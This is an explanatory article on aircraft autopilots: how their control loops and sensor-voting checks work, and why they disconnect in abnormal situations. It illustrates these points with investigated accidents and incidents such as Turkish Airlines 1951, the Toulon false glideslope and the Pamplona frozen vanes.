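# Why autopilots disconnect in abnormal situations, and how pilots recover the aircraft

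## What an autopilot does and what the pilot keeps

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to hold or reach a selected path, height or attitude. Hirschman (2022) writes in *Autopilot* that crews of airliners and business jets often engage it shortly after take-off and disengage it on final approach, so it steers for most of the flight. The pilots stay responsible throughout. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, says in its guidance to manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), that such systems are "primarily intended to assist the flightcrew" with basic control of the aircraft and with steering it from moment to moment. They may also reduce workload, and they can fly a path more accurately than a pilot would by hand, which matters where air traffic rules allow aircraft to pass close above one another.

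Lawrence Sperry invented the first autopilot in 1912 to spare pilots from holding heading and altitude for hours; Hirschman compares it to cruise control in a car. Sperry's device relied on gyroscopes, as the simplest autopilots still do. A gyroscope is a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The FAA's *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter for pilots, describes systems in which a gyroscopic attitude indicator and a magnetic compass control small motors on the flight controls. A single-axis autopilot controls only roll, while a three-axis one also controls pitch and yaw. Designers later coupled autopilots to radio navigation signals, and then replaced the simple, dedicated units with digital systems. A mode is the task the autopilot is currently performing, and digital systems have many more modes and can change mode automatically. The FAA credits these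 systems with better performance and lower workload, but warns that a poorly considered design can confuse the crew.

### Once round the control loop

When an airliner is in level cruise at 35,000 feet with its autopilot in altitude-hold mode, sensors measure the outside air pressure and a computer converts it into an altitude. The autopilot's computer subtracts this reading from the target and calculates a control movement to reduce the difference. Actuators, often called servos, then move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The aircraft climbs or descends slightly, the pressure changes, and the sensors measure again. Avionics engineers call the point where the subtraction happens the summing junction. A diagram in Avionics News (2022) shows one, along with an amplifier and a trim servo.

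Some invented numbers show how the loop behaves. Suppose a gust leaves the aircraft 40 feet low, and the computer follows one rule: for every foot of error, command a climb of 5 feet per minute. Forty feet of error gives 200 feet per minute. At 450 knots, one degree of climb angle produces about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft needs to climb at only a quarter of a degree. As the error shrinks, so does the command:

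| Time after the gust | Measured altitude | Error | Commanded climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 34,960 ft | 40 ft | 200 ft/min |
| 8 seconds | 34,980 ft | 20 ft | 100 ft/min |
| 17 seconds | 34,990 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft/min |
| 25 seconds | 34,995 ft | 5 ft | 25 ft/min |

The example assumes an aircraft that responds at once. Real aircraft take time to respond, so autopilots also damp the motion to keep the aircraft from swinging past its target. *Pitch Axis and Trim* (2026), by the avionics manufacturer Garmin, describes a system that limits how far and how fast the pitch command can change, and combines the command with a damping signal before sending it to the servo. Under the simple rule, an aircraft in air that sinks steadily at 100 feet per minute would also settle 20 feet below its target, because the commanded climb cancels the sink only at that height. Designers usually fix this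 by adding a correction that grows for as long as an error lasts.

Making a long-lasting correction takes a steady force to hold the elevator away from its resting position. Trim is the setting that removes this force. On many small aircraft the pilot trims with a tab on the edge of the elevator, while on most jet transports the whole horizontal tail pivots instead. With an autopilot engaged, trimming is usually automatic and forms a second control loop around the first. In Garmin's system, the pitch servo measures the torque it is holding, and the trim runs in whatever direction reduces that torque. If the trim has not yet removed the force when the autopilot disconnects, the nose will move unless the pilot supplies the force the autopilot was holding.

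Garmin's *Flight Control* describes limits on the speed and torque of the autopilot's servos, and clutches that slip so that a pilot can overpower the motor in an emergency. The autopilot's control authority is the largest control movement it is able or allowed to command.

The pilot sets the loop's target, either directly or by loading a route, and the loop keeps following it whether or not it still suits the purpose of the flight. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, another handbook chapter, an autopilot in heading mode will fly the selected heading "until fuel starvation," regardless of the programmed route.

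### What stays on when the autopilot disconnects

Pilots and journalists often use "the autopilot" to mean several systems. Regulators call three of these, the autopilot, the flight director and autothrust, the "flight guidance system". Disconnection ends the autopilot's control of the aircraft but usually does not turn off the other systems.

| System | What it does | After the autopilot disconnects |
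|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the flight controls | Stops; a pilot must fly by hand |
| Flight director | Displays cues for pitch and bank | Can stay on, for the pilot to follow |
| Autothrust | Controls engine power | Can stay on; it has its own disconnection |
| Flight management system | Stores the route and calculates path and speed targets | Keeps calculating |
| Fly-by-wire control laws | Turn the pilot's stick movements into control-surface movements | Stay, sometimes in a reduced form |

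The flight director combines altitude, speed, heading and navigation data into a command, which appears on the attitude display as a pair of bars or a V-shaped symbol. An engaged autopilot carries out that command, but the pilot can also follow the cues by hand. The FAA lists as a common error that a pilot sees the cues and assumes the autopilot is following them when neither the autopilot nor the pilot is steering.

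The flight management system sits a level above the autopilot. It stores the sequence of waypoints and calculates the speeds and altitudes along the route. The FAA's definition of the flight guidance system includes the connection that delivers the resulting commands, but not the planning.

Fly-by-wire is a layer below all of these. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, an electrical link replaces the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and computers apply a control law to every command, whether it comes from the pilot or the autopilot. The computers keep working when the autopilot is switched off. On some aircraft types they also provide envelope protection, which resists commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range.

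Crews use many combinations of these systems on normal flights. *AC 120-123*, the FAA's advice to airlines on manual flying, includes practice with only the autopilot off, and with the autopilot, flight director and autothrust all off. In an abnormal situation, a fault that disconnects the autopilot can also remove the autothrust or the flight director's cues, because the systems share sensors, and can leave the pilot with a less protective control law.

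### The envelope, the stall and the sensors

Once the autopilot is off, the pilot has to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads it was designed for. The FAA separates a normal envelope, which covers the heights and speeds of practical operation, from an outer limit envelope based on the strength of the structure. The upper speed limit in normal operation is the maximum operating speed, VMO, or at high altitude the maximum Mach number, MMO. An aircraft that flies too slowly can stall.

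A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Increasing this angle increases lift only up to a critical value. Beyond it, the airflow separates from the upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority stresses that the critical angle stays the same even when speed, weight, pitch and bank vary, and that most instrument panels do not show the angle of attack. Pilots mostly use airspeed as a substitute, but the speed at which a wing stalls varies. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the wing must support twice the aircraft's weight. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises by a factor of about 1.4, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots with its wings level stalls at about 170 knots in the turn. A wing can also stall with the nose pointing down, because a stall depends on the angle of attack.

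An autopilot can stall an aircraft. The FAA warns pilots of light aircraft that, in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft "will fly itself into a stall" if the pilot selects a climb steeper than the engine can sustain. The autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the climb rate while the speed falls. US rules require large transport aircraft to have some means of avoiding such departures from the normal speed range while the guidance system is in use.

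The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* defines an upset as an unintended departure from the conditions that pilots normally meet in flight or training, meaning a pitch of more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, a bank of more than 45 degrees, or an unsuitable speed within those limits. The FAA does not expect an autopilot to cope if a pilot engages it in an unusual attitude outside the normal envelope, unless its makers designed it for that.

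Both the pilot and the autopilot depend on air data, the speeds and heights that computers derive from pressure and airflow sensors. The FAA's *Flight Instruments* describes two kinds of pressure sensor. A pitot probe, a small tube facing forward, captures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Static ports on the side of the aircraft sense static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air alone. The system subtracts static pressure from total pressure to find the pressure due to motion, which it uses to calculate airspeed. It calculates altitude from static pressure only. A blocked pitot probe therefore corrupts the airspeed, and a blocked static port corrupts both airspeed and altitude. Pitot probes have heaters to keep ice out and a drain hole to let water escape.

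Even working sensors measure something slightly different from what the pilot cares about. In one of the FAA's examples, a pilot arrives at Abilene, Texas, with the altimeter still set to 29.94 inches of mercury when the local setting is 29.69. An inch of mercury corresponds to roughly 1,000 feet of altitude, so the altimeter reads 250 feet too high. An autopilot holding an indicated 2,600 feet would keep the aircraft at about 2,350 feet and detect no error.

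### Ordinary conditions, rare ones and faults

For certification, the FAA sorts the conditions in which an autopilot must work into three classes. Normal conditions are free of faults and are those that aircraft typically meet in service, such as light turbulence or moderate gusts. Rare normal conditions are also free of faults, but the environment is severe. Examples are severe turbulence and asymmetric icing, in which ice builds up unevenly and the autopilot has to hold a sustained command close to the limit of its authority. Non-normal conditions usually come from failures, such as a stopped engine or a large fuel imbalance between the wing tanks.

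The FAA concedes that drawing the boundaries between these classes unavoidably involves some subjectivity, and that the same weather may affect two aircraft models very differently. The autopilot does not necessarily have to disconnect outside the normal class. In rough air or after an engine failure, it may help the crew considerably, but it may also reach the limit of its control authority.

The classes describe the state of the air and of the aircraft, not whether the current plan still makes sense. By this definition, a fault-free airliner in smooth air is in a normal condition even if it is holding a heading that will eventually take it into a mountain. Situational judgement means recognising from the whole picture that the plan no longer fits, and US guidance leaves it to the crew.

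### Who flies, and who watches

Airline crews divide the work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path and energy, and a pilot monitoring, who supports the pilot flying, tracks clearances and the aircraft's state, and steps in if necessary. The captain can take either role. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's advice to airlines on procedures and training, holds that the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, "whether autoflight systems are on or off," and so treats the autopilot as one of the pilot's tools. It also cautions airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, since these can shift responsibility for the flight path from the pilots to the equipment.

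Monitoring means comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, so the pilot has to know what to expect. The FAA recommends that pilots keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is engaged. It also asks airlines to teach pilots a reasonableness check, which is to compare the data going into and coming out of automated systems with rules of thumb and ask, "Does the information make sense?"

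One of its training examples shows the intended sequence. After a change to the flight management system, the pilot flying expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft rolls left, the power increases and the nose starts to rise. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrust and flies the aircraft back to the intended path. In this case, the pilot notices the problem first and chooses to disconnect.

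When an autopilot disconnects automatically because of a limit or a disagreement between sensors, a pilot may have to take over before either pilot has noticed a problem. US rules require a visual and an aural warning when this happens because, as the FAA explains, a pilot must take manual control immediately. The warning shows that someone has to fly, but it may not identify what has gone wrong. Noticing a problem and acting on it are therefore separate jobs in any abnormal situation, and the safety of the flight can depend on how the aircraft's designers and its crew have divided them.

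## Why an autopilot cannot tell that something is wrong

An autopilot's computers can check a sensor reading in three ways. A validity check tests whether the sensor is working. Sensor units usually send a status label with each reading, and the computer ignores any reading whose label marks a failure. A limit check compares the reading with a fixed range or threshold. A plausibility check compares it with other information about the flight, such as a second sensor's reading, the distance to the runway or the aircraft's motion. Conventional autopilots do validity and limit checks well, but they check plausibility only where a designer foresaw a particular conflict and wrote a comparison to catch it.

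On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was descending towards Amsterdam when one of its two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio echo from the ground, gave a height of minus 8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) explains that this height cannot occur in reality, but it was within the altimeter's design range and the altimeter labelled it as usable. The reading therefore passed both the validity check and the limit check. Comparing it with the reading from the other radio altimeter, which was working, would have exposed the error.

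The simpler checks catch most faults, about four in five by Boeing's estimates for 2008. Across the 737 generation to which this aircraft belonged, Boeing estimated that there were 2,075 cases in which a radio altimeter failed openly or the display showed an error message, and another 456 in which one of the two altimeters supplied a wrong height without any warning. A validity check also works only if the software ignores data labelled as invalid. In tests after the accident, investigators found that a newer type of autothrottle acted on heights labelled "non computed data", although its design required it to ignore them.

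### How sensors outvote one another

Airliners carry two or three of each important sensor. A computer with only two readings can detect a disagreement but cannot determine from the readings alone which one is wrong. If there is a third sensor, the computer can use the two readings that agree and reject the other.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how the Airbus A320 family compares its angle-of-attack sensors. Three small vanes turn with the airflow, and each feeds its own air data unit. The flight-control computers average the three results and reject any unit whose result differs from the average by more than a set threshold. For everything else, they use only units 1 and 2 unless they have rejected one of them, so the third vane normally serves as a check on the other two.

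Suppose the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and the threshold is 1.5 degrees (both figures are invented). One vane is stuck at 5 degrees in the first row of the table, and two vanes are stuck at 5 degrees in the second.

| Fault | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | Average | Distance from average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vane stuck | 2° | 2° | 5° | 3° | 1°, 1°, 2° | Computer rejects vane 3, which is wrong |
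| Two vanes stuck | 5° | 5° | 2° | 4° | 1°, 1°, 2° | Computer rejects vane 3, which is right |

The distances from the average are the same in both rows. When two vanes agree, the third always lies twice as far from the average as they do, whether or not its reading is correct. Taking the middle value instead of comparing each reading with the average would not help, because the middle value is always the one the two vanes agree on, which is 2 degrees in the first row and 5 degrees in the second.

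Voting therefore relies on sensors failing independently. If each vane fails independently once in 100,000 flight hours, two of the three will fail within the same hour about once in three billion hours. But suppose one failure in every thousand has a cause the vanes share, such as a design fault or a layer of ice, and disables two of them at once. Two vanes would then fail together once in 100 million hours, about thirty times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more sensors of the same kind does little to prevent it.

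Such failures are rare but have happened. Airbus' *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application* describes an A330 in November 2012 that had newly designed conical cover plates around its angle-of-attack probes. According to a directive from the US Department of Transportation, all the sensors became blocked during the climb, the autopilot disconnected, and the protection against high angles of attack activated when the Mach number increased. Operators went back to flat plates. Ice in several pitot probes at once also began the sequence that led to the loss of Air France 447 in 2009.

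Matching false readings can also keep a protection from acting when the aircraft needs it. On 27 November 2008, an A320 on a check flight stalled and fell into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* attributes the accident to water that entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors during preparations for repainting and later froze. The two sensors stuck at almost identical values, according to Code7700, a website for pilots that draws on the official report. The Flight Safety Foundation says the pilots did not know the sensors were blocked. They were slowing the aircraft for a low-speed test and waiting for a protection that did not act.

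The checks usually catch the kinds of faults that designers anticipate, but occasionally false data from a single unit gets through. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that two minutes later the flight-control computers responded to spikes in angle of attack by commanding the nose down. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the injured included at least 110 passengers. Its notice *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes a limitation in the algorithm that let several spikes from one unit through "in a very specific situation". Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the bureau's finding that this was the only known example in over 28 million flight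 hours on the A330 and A340.

### A real signal in the wrong place: Toulon, 2019

Voting compares readings from sensors that measure the same quantity. It cannot help when the sensors correctly measure a misleading signal, as they did on an Air France Airbus A318 near Toulon on 20 December 2019.

The aircraft was approaching Hyères airport on an instrument landing system, a set of radio beams that guides aircraft to a runway. One beam, the glideslope, marks the descent path, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. *A global safety deficiency* (Schuurman, 2016) explains that this beam carries two tones, one for "fly up" and one for "fly down", and that the receiver measures the difference between them. The tones are equal on the 3-degree path, but the antenna also produces unwanted signal patterns above it. Flight tests of the three main antenna types for the Dutch Safety Board and the FAA found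 that the signal always reverses at 9 degrees and sometimes also at about 6.

The reversal causes the autopilot's corrections to increase the error. An aircraft just above the 3-degree path receives "fly down" and descends towards the path. Just above the 9-degree line, it receives "fly up" instead, so it climbs further from the line and continues to receive the same command.

The BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS* (2021), the final report of France's accident investigators, describes how a tailwind of up to 50 knots on the approach pushed the aircraft towards the runway faster than the crew had allowed for. Twelve nautical miles out, the aircraft was about 1,350 feet above the 3-degree path, and the crew intended to descend onto it. But they had earlier selected an altitude of 1,900 feet, in line with a clearance, and had not changed it, so the autopilot levelled off there while the path continued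 down towards the runway.

The aircraft then flew level into the reversed region. The autopilot's glideslope mode engaged automatically when the measured deviation fell within the beam-capture limit. The autopilot commanded the nose down for about three seconds, too briefly to change the flight path. Then the aircraft crossed the 9-degree line and the command reversed. The pitch rose from 1 degree to 30 degrees nose up in roughly 20 seconds. Airspeed fell to 96 knots, 2 knots above the stalling speed in unaccelerated flight.

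The signal was valid and the deviation was within limits. The BEA found that the aircraft's systems "do not check the consistency of the glide signal" with other information such as distance and altitude. Such a check could have revealed that the aircraft was three times as high as it should have been. At 1,900 feet on a 9-degree line, it was about 2 nautical miles from the antenna, where the 3-degree path is only about 630 feet up. Air France has since taught its pilots a version of this check that they can do in their heads. They double their height in thousands of feet to get the distance, in nautical miles, at which a 5-degree path would pass through their position. If the runway is closer than that, they risk capturing a false signal.

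The crew had several other clues. The glideslope pointer showed that the aircraft was well above the path, and the aircraft passed the final approach fix, a checkpoint 5.3 miles from the runway, 500 feet too high. The display also showed the mode change when the autopilot began to level off. Neither pilot noticed while they were in cloud, extending the flaps and then reading the landing checklist. They later described the increase in pitch as barely perceptible.

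The air traffic controller noticed a problem despite having no display of the aircraft's vertical profile. The controller had offered the crew a holding pattern to lose height and, while the nose was rising, told them to abandon the approach, but they did not acknowledge the instruction. A low-energy alarm sounded 1 minute 25 seconds after the unnoticed mode change, and envelope protection activated two seconds later. The co-pilot applied full thrust and the crew disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft climbed away and landed safely from a second approach. The co-pilot said afterwards that he had not known they were in a false beam, and the captain attributed the low speed to a sudden change in the wind.

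The hazard was already known. In May 2013, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Eindhoven had pitched up to about 24.5 degrees after capturing a false glideslope. Schuurman, who worked as an investigator for the Dutch Safety Board, reports that a search of a US database of voluntary safety reports found 19 similar events. Routine inspections had missed the reversal because they examine the signal around the 3-degree path, and international rules do not require checks above 5.25 degrees. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Dutch investigation, the crews in the Eindhoven event and four similar ones all knew they were above the normal path.

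Airbus had also developed a remedy called anti-pitch-up protection, but the A318 did not have it. While the autopilot is capturing a glideslope, this software prevents the guidance commands from putting the aircraft into a climb, so an aircraft that captures the false signal stays level. The software can do this without identifying the false beam, because an aircraft joining a descent path does not need to climb. The protection is standard on the A350, A380 and A320neo, and the BEA expected it to become available progressively for the older A320 family from 2023.

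### Two altimeters and one throttle: Turkish Airlines 1951

In 2009, the left radio altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 wrongly read minus 8 feet. The right one was correct, but the autothrottle and the autopilot used different altimeters.

The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot engaged, which took its height readings from the right altimeter. The autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was engaged, and would switch to the right one only if the left one marked its data as unusable. The Dutch Safety Board says this arrangement was left over from the original 737 design, which gave priority to the captain's side.

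Just before touchdown, a 737's autothrottle normally closes the throttles in a mode called "retard flare". This mode engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to capture one. On flight 1951, the false height satisfied the first condition. The aircraft met the last condition when the crew left 2,000 feet in vertical-speed mode. The autothrottle then reduced the engines to idle as though the aircraft were about to land. Meanwhile, the autopilot captured the glideslope and raised the nose to stay on it as the speed fell.

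At first, idle power suited the plan. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto the approach close to the runway and above the glideslope, so the crew needed to descend and slow down at the same time, and this masked the fault. The Board estimates that for about the first 75 seconds the aircraft's behaviour matched what the crew had asked for. After that, the engines should have sped up again, and the pilots had to notice that they had not. The Board lists the signs available to them, timed from the moment the aircraft left 2,000 feet:

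| Time | What the crew could have seen |
|---|---|
| About 2 seconds | The display of the autothrottle's mode changes to "RETARD" |
| About 60 seconds | Thrust stays at idle after the crew selects landing flaps |
| About 85 seconds | The nose rises beyond the usual 5 degrees, towards 10 |
| About 90 seconds | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| About 100 seconds | The control columns shake to warn of an approaching stall |

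Earlier, during the descent, landing-gear warnings had sounded repeatedly because another system was using the false height, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter". A third pilot, who was observing because the first officer was still in training, later pointed out the altimeter fault. The crew had therefore recognised that a sensor was faulty, but they could not have learned from any manual or training course that this sensor controlled the throttles even when the right autopilot was flying. The Board concluded that nobody could have expected them to work out the risk from the information they had.

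Even without that knowledge, the pilots could have seen that the aircraft was too slow. It dropped below the selected speed of 144 knots at about 750 feet. By then the pilots were completing the landing checklist late, and the observer was passing messages to and from the cabin. The stall warning came at about 460 feet. Someone, probably the first officer, pushed the throttles partly forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back to idle as the captain took control. The pilots selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning. The aircraft stalled and hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people.

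A check that could catch this kind of error already existed. From 2006 onward, new 737s had a different make of autothrottle, which compared the two radio altimeters and allowed the retard flare mode only if their readings agreed to within 20 feet. On flight 1951, the readings differed by roughly 2,000 feet when the mode engaged. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle that could not run the new software, and regulators had not made the comparison mandatory for any aircraft. The Board's tests also showed that, even with the comparison, the mode could sometimes engage when it should not.

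### Two frozen vanes: Pamplona, 2014

On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao. Airbus' analysis of the recorded data, included in the BFU's interim report, shows that all three worked normally at take-off. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and minus 35 degrees Celsius, vanes 1 and 2 stuck at readings of about 4.5 degrees. Those readings were plausible at first and became misleading only as the flight continued.

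The aircraft has a protection that lowers the nose if the angle of attack goes above a threshold. The threshold falls as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees at Mach 0.675, while the computers were still receiving a frozen reading of 4.5 degrees.

The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. With an autopilot engaged, the flight-control protection allows an extra degree before the autopilot disconnects and the protection takes over. Disconnecting the autopilot removed that extra degree, so the protection immediately pushed the nose down.

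Normally the computers lower the nose until the measured angle comes down to the threshold. Here the measured angle would stay at 4.5 degrees however far the real angle fell, so the computers kept commanding the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to about 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing some 4,000 feet. He then had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. About a minute after the descent began, the computers compared the three vanes and rejected the third, which was the only one working.

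The pilots noticed the problem before the protection acted. On the speed display, the commander had seen the band marking the protection's threshold rise unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate, and then took manual control. After recovering the aircraft, the crew checked the displayed airspeed against their handbook, which lists the pitch and engine power that should produce a given speed. The computers had not made this check. The figures matched, so the crew concluded that the airspeed was correct, but they found no procedure for their situation.

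Technicians on the ground solved the problem by data link. The aircraft had automatically sent them the angles from all three units. They first suggested switching off unit 3, which made no difference. At 08:52, they told the crew that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off air data unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so the flight controls changed to alternate law, which has fewer protections. The nose-down command stopped, the autopilot became available again, and the aircraft landed safely at its destination.

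### Sensor failure, crew failure or missing judgement?

One could argue that better sensors or better crews would have prevented all of these cases, so none of them concerns judgement. There is evidence for this. After Pamplona, Airbus introduced probes that are less likely to block at a high reading, and a later rule published by the US Department of Transportation required operators to replace certain sensors on the A320 family. For the case near Toulon, the factors the BEA lists include insufficient monitoring of the glideslope and the crew's failure to take account of the controller's instruction. On flight 1951, the airline's rules called for the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, because the speed, thrust, flaps and checklist did not yet meet the conditions for continuing. If he had, the aircraft would probably have climbed away with plenty of height to spare.

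But no sensor failed near Toulon. The antenna normally produces the reversed signal as a by-product, and the receiver measured it correctly, so a more accurate receiver would not have helped. The Dutch Safety Board's *Pitch-up Upsets due to ILS False Glide Slope* describes the hazard as "a dangerous response of the autopilot" to the landing system. In the other two cases sensors did fail, but each aircraft still had a sensor giving a correct reading. On flight 1951, the autothrottle did not use that reading. Near Pamplona, the computers used it only for comparison and then rejected it.

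The autothrottle did not check whether the radio height was plausible, so Boeing's design relied on the pilots to do it. In June 2004, five years before the Amsterdam accident, Boeing's safety review board discussed two flights on which a negative radio height had triggered the retard flare mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in and recover. The Dutch Safety Board considered that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004 and told the airlines. Nobody had told the pilots of flight 1951 that they were expected to make this check, and all three were busy when the fault became visible.

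People also judge plausibility poorly when an event is rare enough. After Pamplona, Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off two air data units if the protection acted wrongly or seemed about to. Airbus later reported six cases in which crews had used the procedure by mistake and none in which they had used it correctly. In one of the six, an A340 crew responded to an overspeed warning by pulling the nose up hard, which also raised the protection band on the display. The pilots mistook the raised band for a sign of the fault and switched off two healthy units. The aircraft then climbed with its engines at idle, and the stall warning sounded four times.

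An automatic check has the same difficulty with rare events. Airbus counts one wrongful activation of the protection in more than 300 million flight hours on aircraft with the original flat plates. If a new check wrongly intervened once in 10 million hours, it would still produce 30 false interventions for every real event it caught. Each could disable a protection that was working properly. Designers therefore have good reason to add narrow comparisons whose effects they can predict, such as a 20-foot limit on the difference between two altimeters. But they usually add one after an incident has shown the need for it, and older aircraft may never get it.

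Airbus' permanent fix for the Pamplona fault has two parts. The first is improved monitoring that can detect several probes blocked at consistent values. The second, which Airbus calls a "watchdog", operates at high speed and compares the protection's activity with the aircraft's actual behaviour. If the two are inconsistent, it disables the protection without having to identify the failed probe. Airbus expects the watchdog, which the A350 and A380 already had, to catch unforeseen causes. It covers only one function, however, and researchers are trying to recognise a much wider range of abnormal situations with software trained on recorded flights. Detecting a problem does not settle what the aircraft should do next. The watchdog switches a function off and leaves more of the flying to the pilot, as most autopilots do when they can no longer rely on their data.

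## What makes an autopilot disconnect

Unreliable data is one of four main reasons why an autopilot disconnects automatically. The others are that the aircraft has passed a limit on attitude, speed or angle of attack, that the autopilot cannot follow its current mode, and that a computer, power supply or actuator has failed. Pilots can also disconnect it themselves with a button on the control wheel or sidestick or, on many types, by pushing hard enough on the controls. The details differ between aircraft types, but this is the usual pattern:

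| Trigger | What the system measures | What usually happens | What the crew sees and hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit passed | Bank, pitch, speed or angle of attack | The autopilot disconnects; on some types a flight-control protection takes over | Disconnection warning, often with an overspeed or stall warning |
| Missing or inconsistent data | Status labels, and differences between sensors | The autopilot disconnects, often together with the flight director and autothrust | Disconnection warning and fault messages; the flight director cues may vanish |
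| A mode it cannot follow | Whether the guidance signal is usable and the aircraft can respond | The autopilot changes to another mode or disconnects | A change in the mode display, an alert, or the disconnection warning |
| A computer, power or actuator fault | Self-tests, electrical supply, and how the servos respond to commands | The autopilot disconnects, or a second autopilot continues | Disconnection warning or a lesser alert, with a fault message |

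The crew cannot tell from the disconnection warning which of these triggers caused it. Airbus uses the same sound, a bugle call named the "cavalry charge", when a pilot presses the disconnect button and when the angle of attack gets too high. On an A340, according to BEA's *Serious incident on 22 July 2011 in cruise at FL350* (2012), a warning light also flashes, an amber "AP OFF" message appears on the central display, and the label "AP1" disappears from the strip that shows the active modes. To find the cause, the pilots have to read the fault messages and compare their instruments while one of them flies.

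### Faulty data and failed computers

Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* attributes most reported losses of automatic flight to a failure or reset of the flight management system. On A320-family and A330 aircraft without a later upgrade, such a reset disconnects the autopilot, flight director and autothrust together. The aircraft may be flying normally at the time, with every sensor working. The pilots lose route guidance as well as functions that need no route, such as holding a heading or an altitude.

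The autopilot also uses data on whether the landing gear is extended and whether the aircraft's weight is compressing it. Two interface units supply this data. On older A320-family aircraft, all three guidance functions disconnect if both units fail. Newer ones have another source for the data.

The original Airbus design requires at least two independent airspeed sources that agree. An aircraft with three air data units can lose one and continue under autopilot. If it loses a second, the computers have nothing to compare the remaining one with, so they disconnect the autopilot even if that unit's reading is correct. This is reasonable because an autopilot following a false airspeed could fly the aircraft into a stall. But the pilot then takes over with the same doubtful readings and without the flight director. Airbus now offers an upgrade that calculates a backup airspeed, which lets the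 autopilot stay connected.

Computers also check for internal faults. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews, explains that many modern aircraft run self-tests continuously and usually display a message when one fails. A typical actuator test compares the commanded movement with the actual movement. A lasting difference may mean that the servo has jammed or is moving without a command.

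If an aircraft has several autopilots engaged, losing one does not necessarily end automatic control. The FAA asks for a caution, the level of alert below a warning, if the crew must know about the loss immediately and may have to act. If they only need to know about it, a lower-level advisory is enough.

According to the guide for crews, an aircraft that loses its autopilot altogether can no longer use airspace with reduced vertical separation, where aircraft cruise only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The crew must tell air traffic control and get clearance to descend below 29,000 feet. The aircraft also cannot make the instrument approaches reserved for the lowest visibility, unless the captain uses emergency authority because there is no other option.

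### When the autopilot cannot follow its mode

Some autopilot modes depend on an outside signal. For example, an autopilot following a landing beam cannot continue in that mode if the beam or its receiver fails. The FAA wants the crew to know immediately. Designers can have the autopilot disconnect, with the usual warning, or keep it engaged in a different mode, with a separate sound or visual alert. A changed label on the mode display may not be enough, because busy crews have missed it in service.

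In other cases the signal is fine but the aircraft cannot do what the pilot selected. For example, the autopilot may keep raising the nose to hold a climb rate that the engines cannot sustain. A fault check does not detect this because nothing has failed. For a similar mode that holds a selected climb angle, the FAA has accepted designs that switch to a speed-protecting mode and designs that alert the crew in time.

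Contradictory data can make every available command look wrong. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that was climbing out of Perth on 1 August 2005 when its airspeed display showed it approaching both the overspeed limit and the stall limit at once. Raising the nose would help with an overspeed but make a stall more likely, and lowering it would do the opposite. The autopilot's pitch mode failed, and the crew disconnected the autopilot by hand. The aircraft climbed from 38,000 to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots.

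### Limits on speed, angle of attack and bank

The A340's maximum operating Mach number (MMO) is 0.86, and its overspeed warning sounds at 0.866. The autopilot stays engaged beyond that. According to Airbus, it disconnects on the A330 and A340 only when a smoothed version of the Mach number exceeds MMO by 0.03, which is 0.89 on the A340.

At low speeds, Airbus bases the autopilot's disconnect limit on angle of attack, so the limit has no fixed equivalent in knots. On the A321, the autopilot disconnects one degree above the angle at which the flight-control protection begins, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014).

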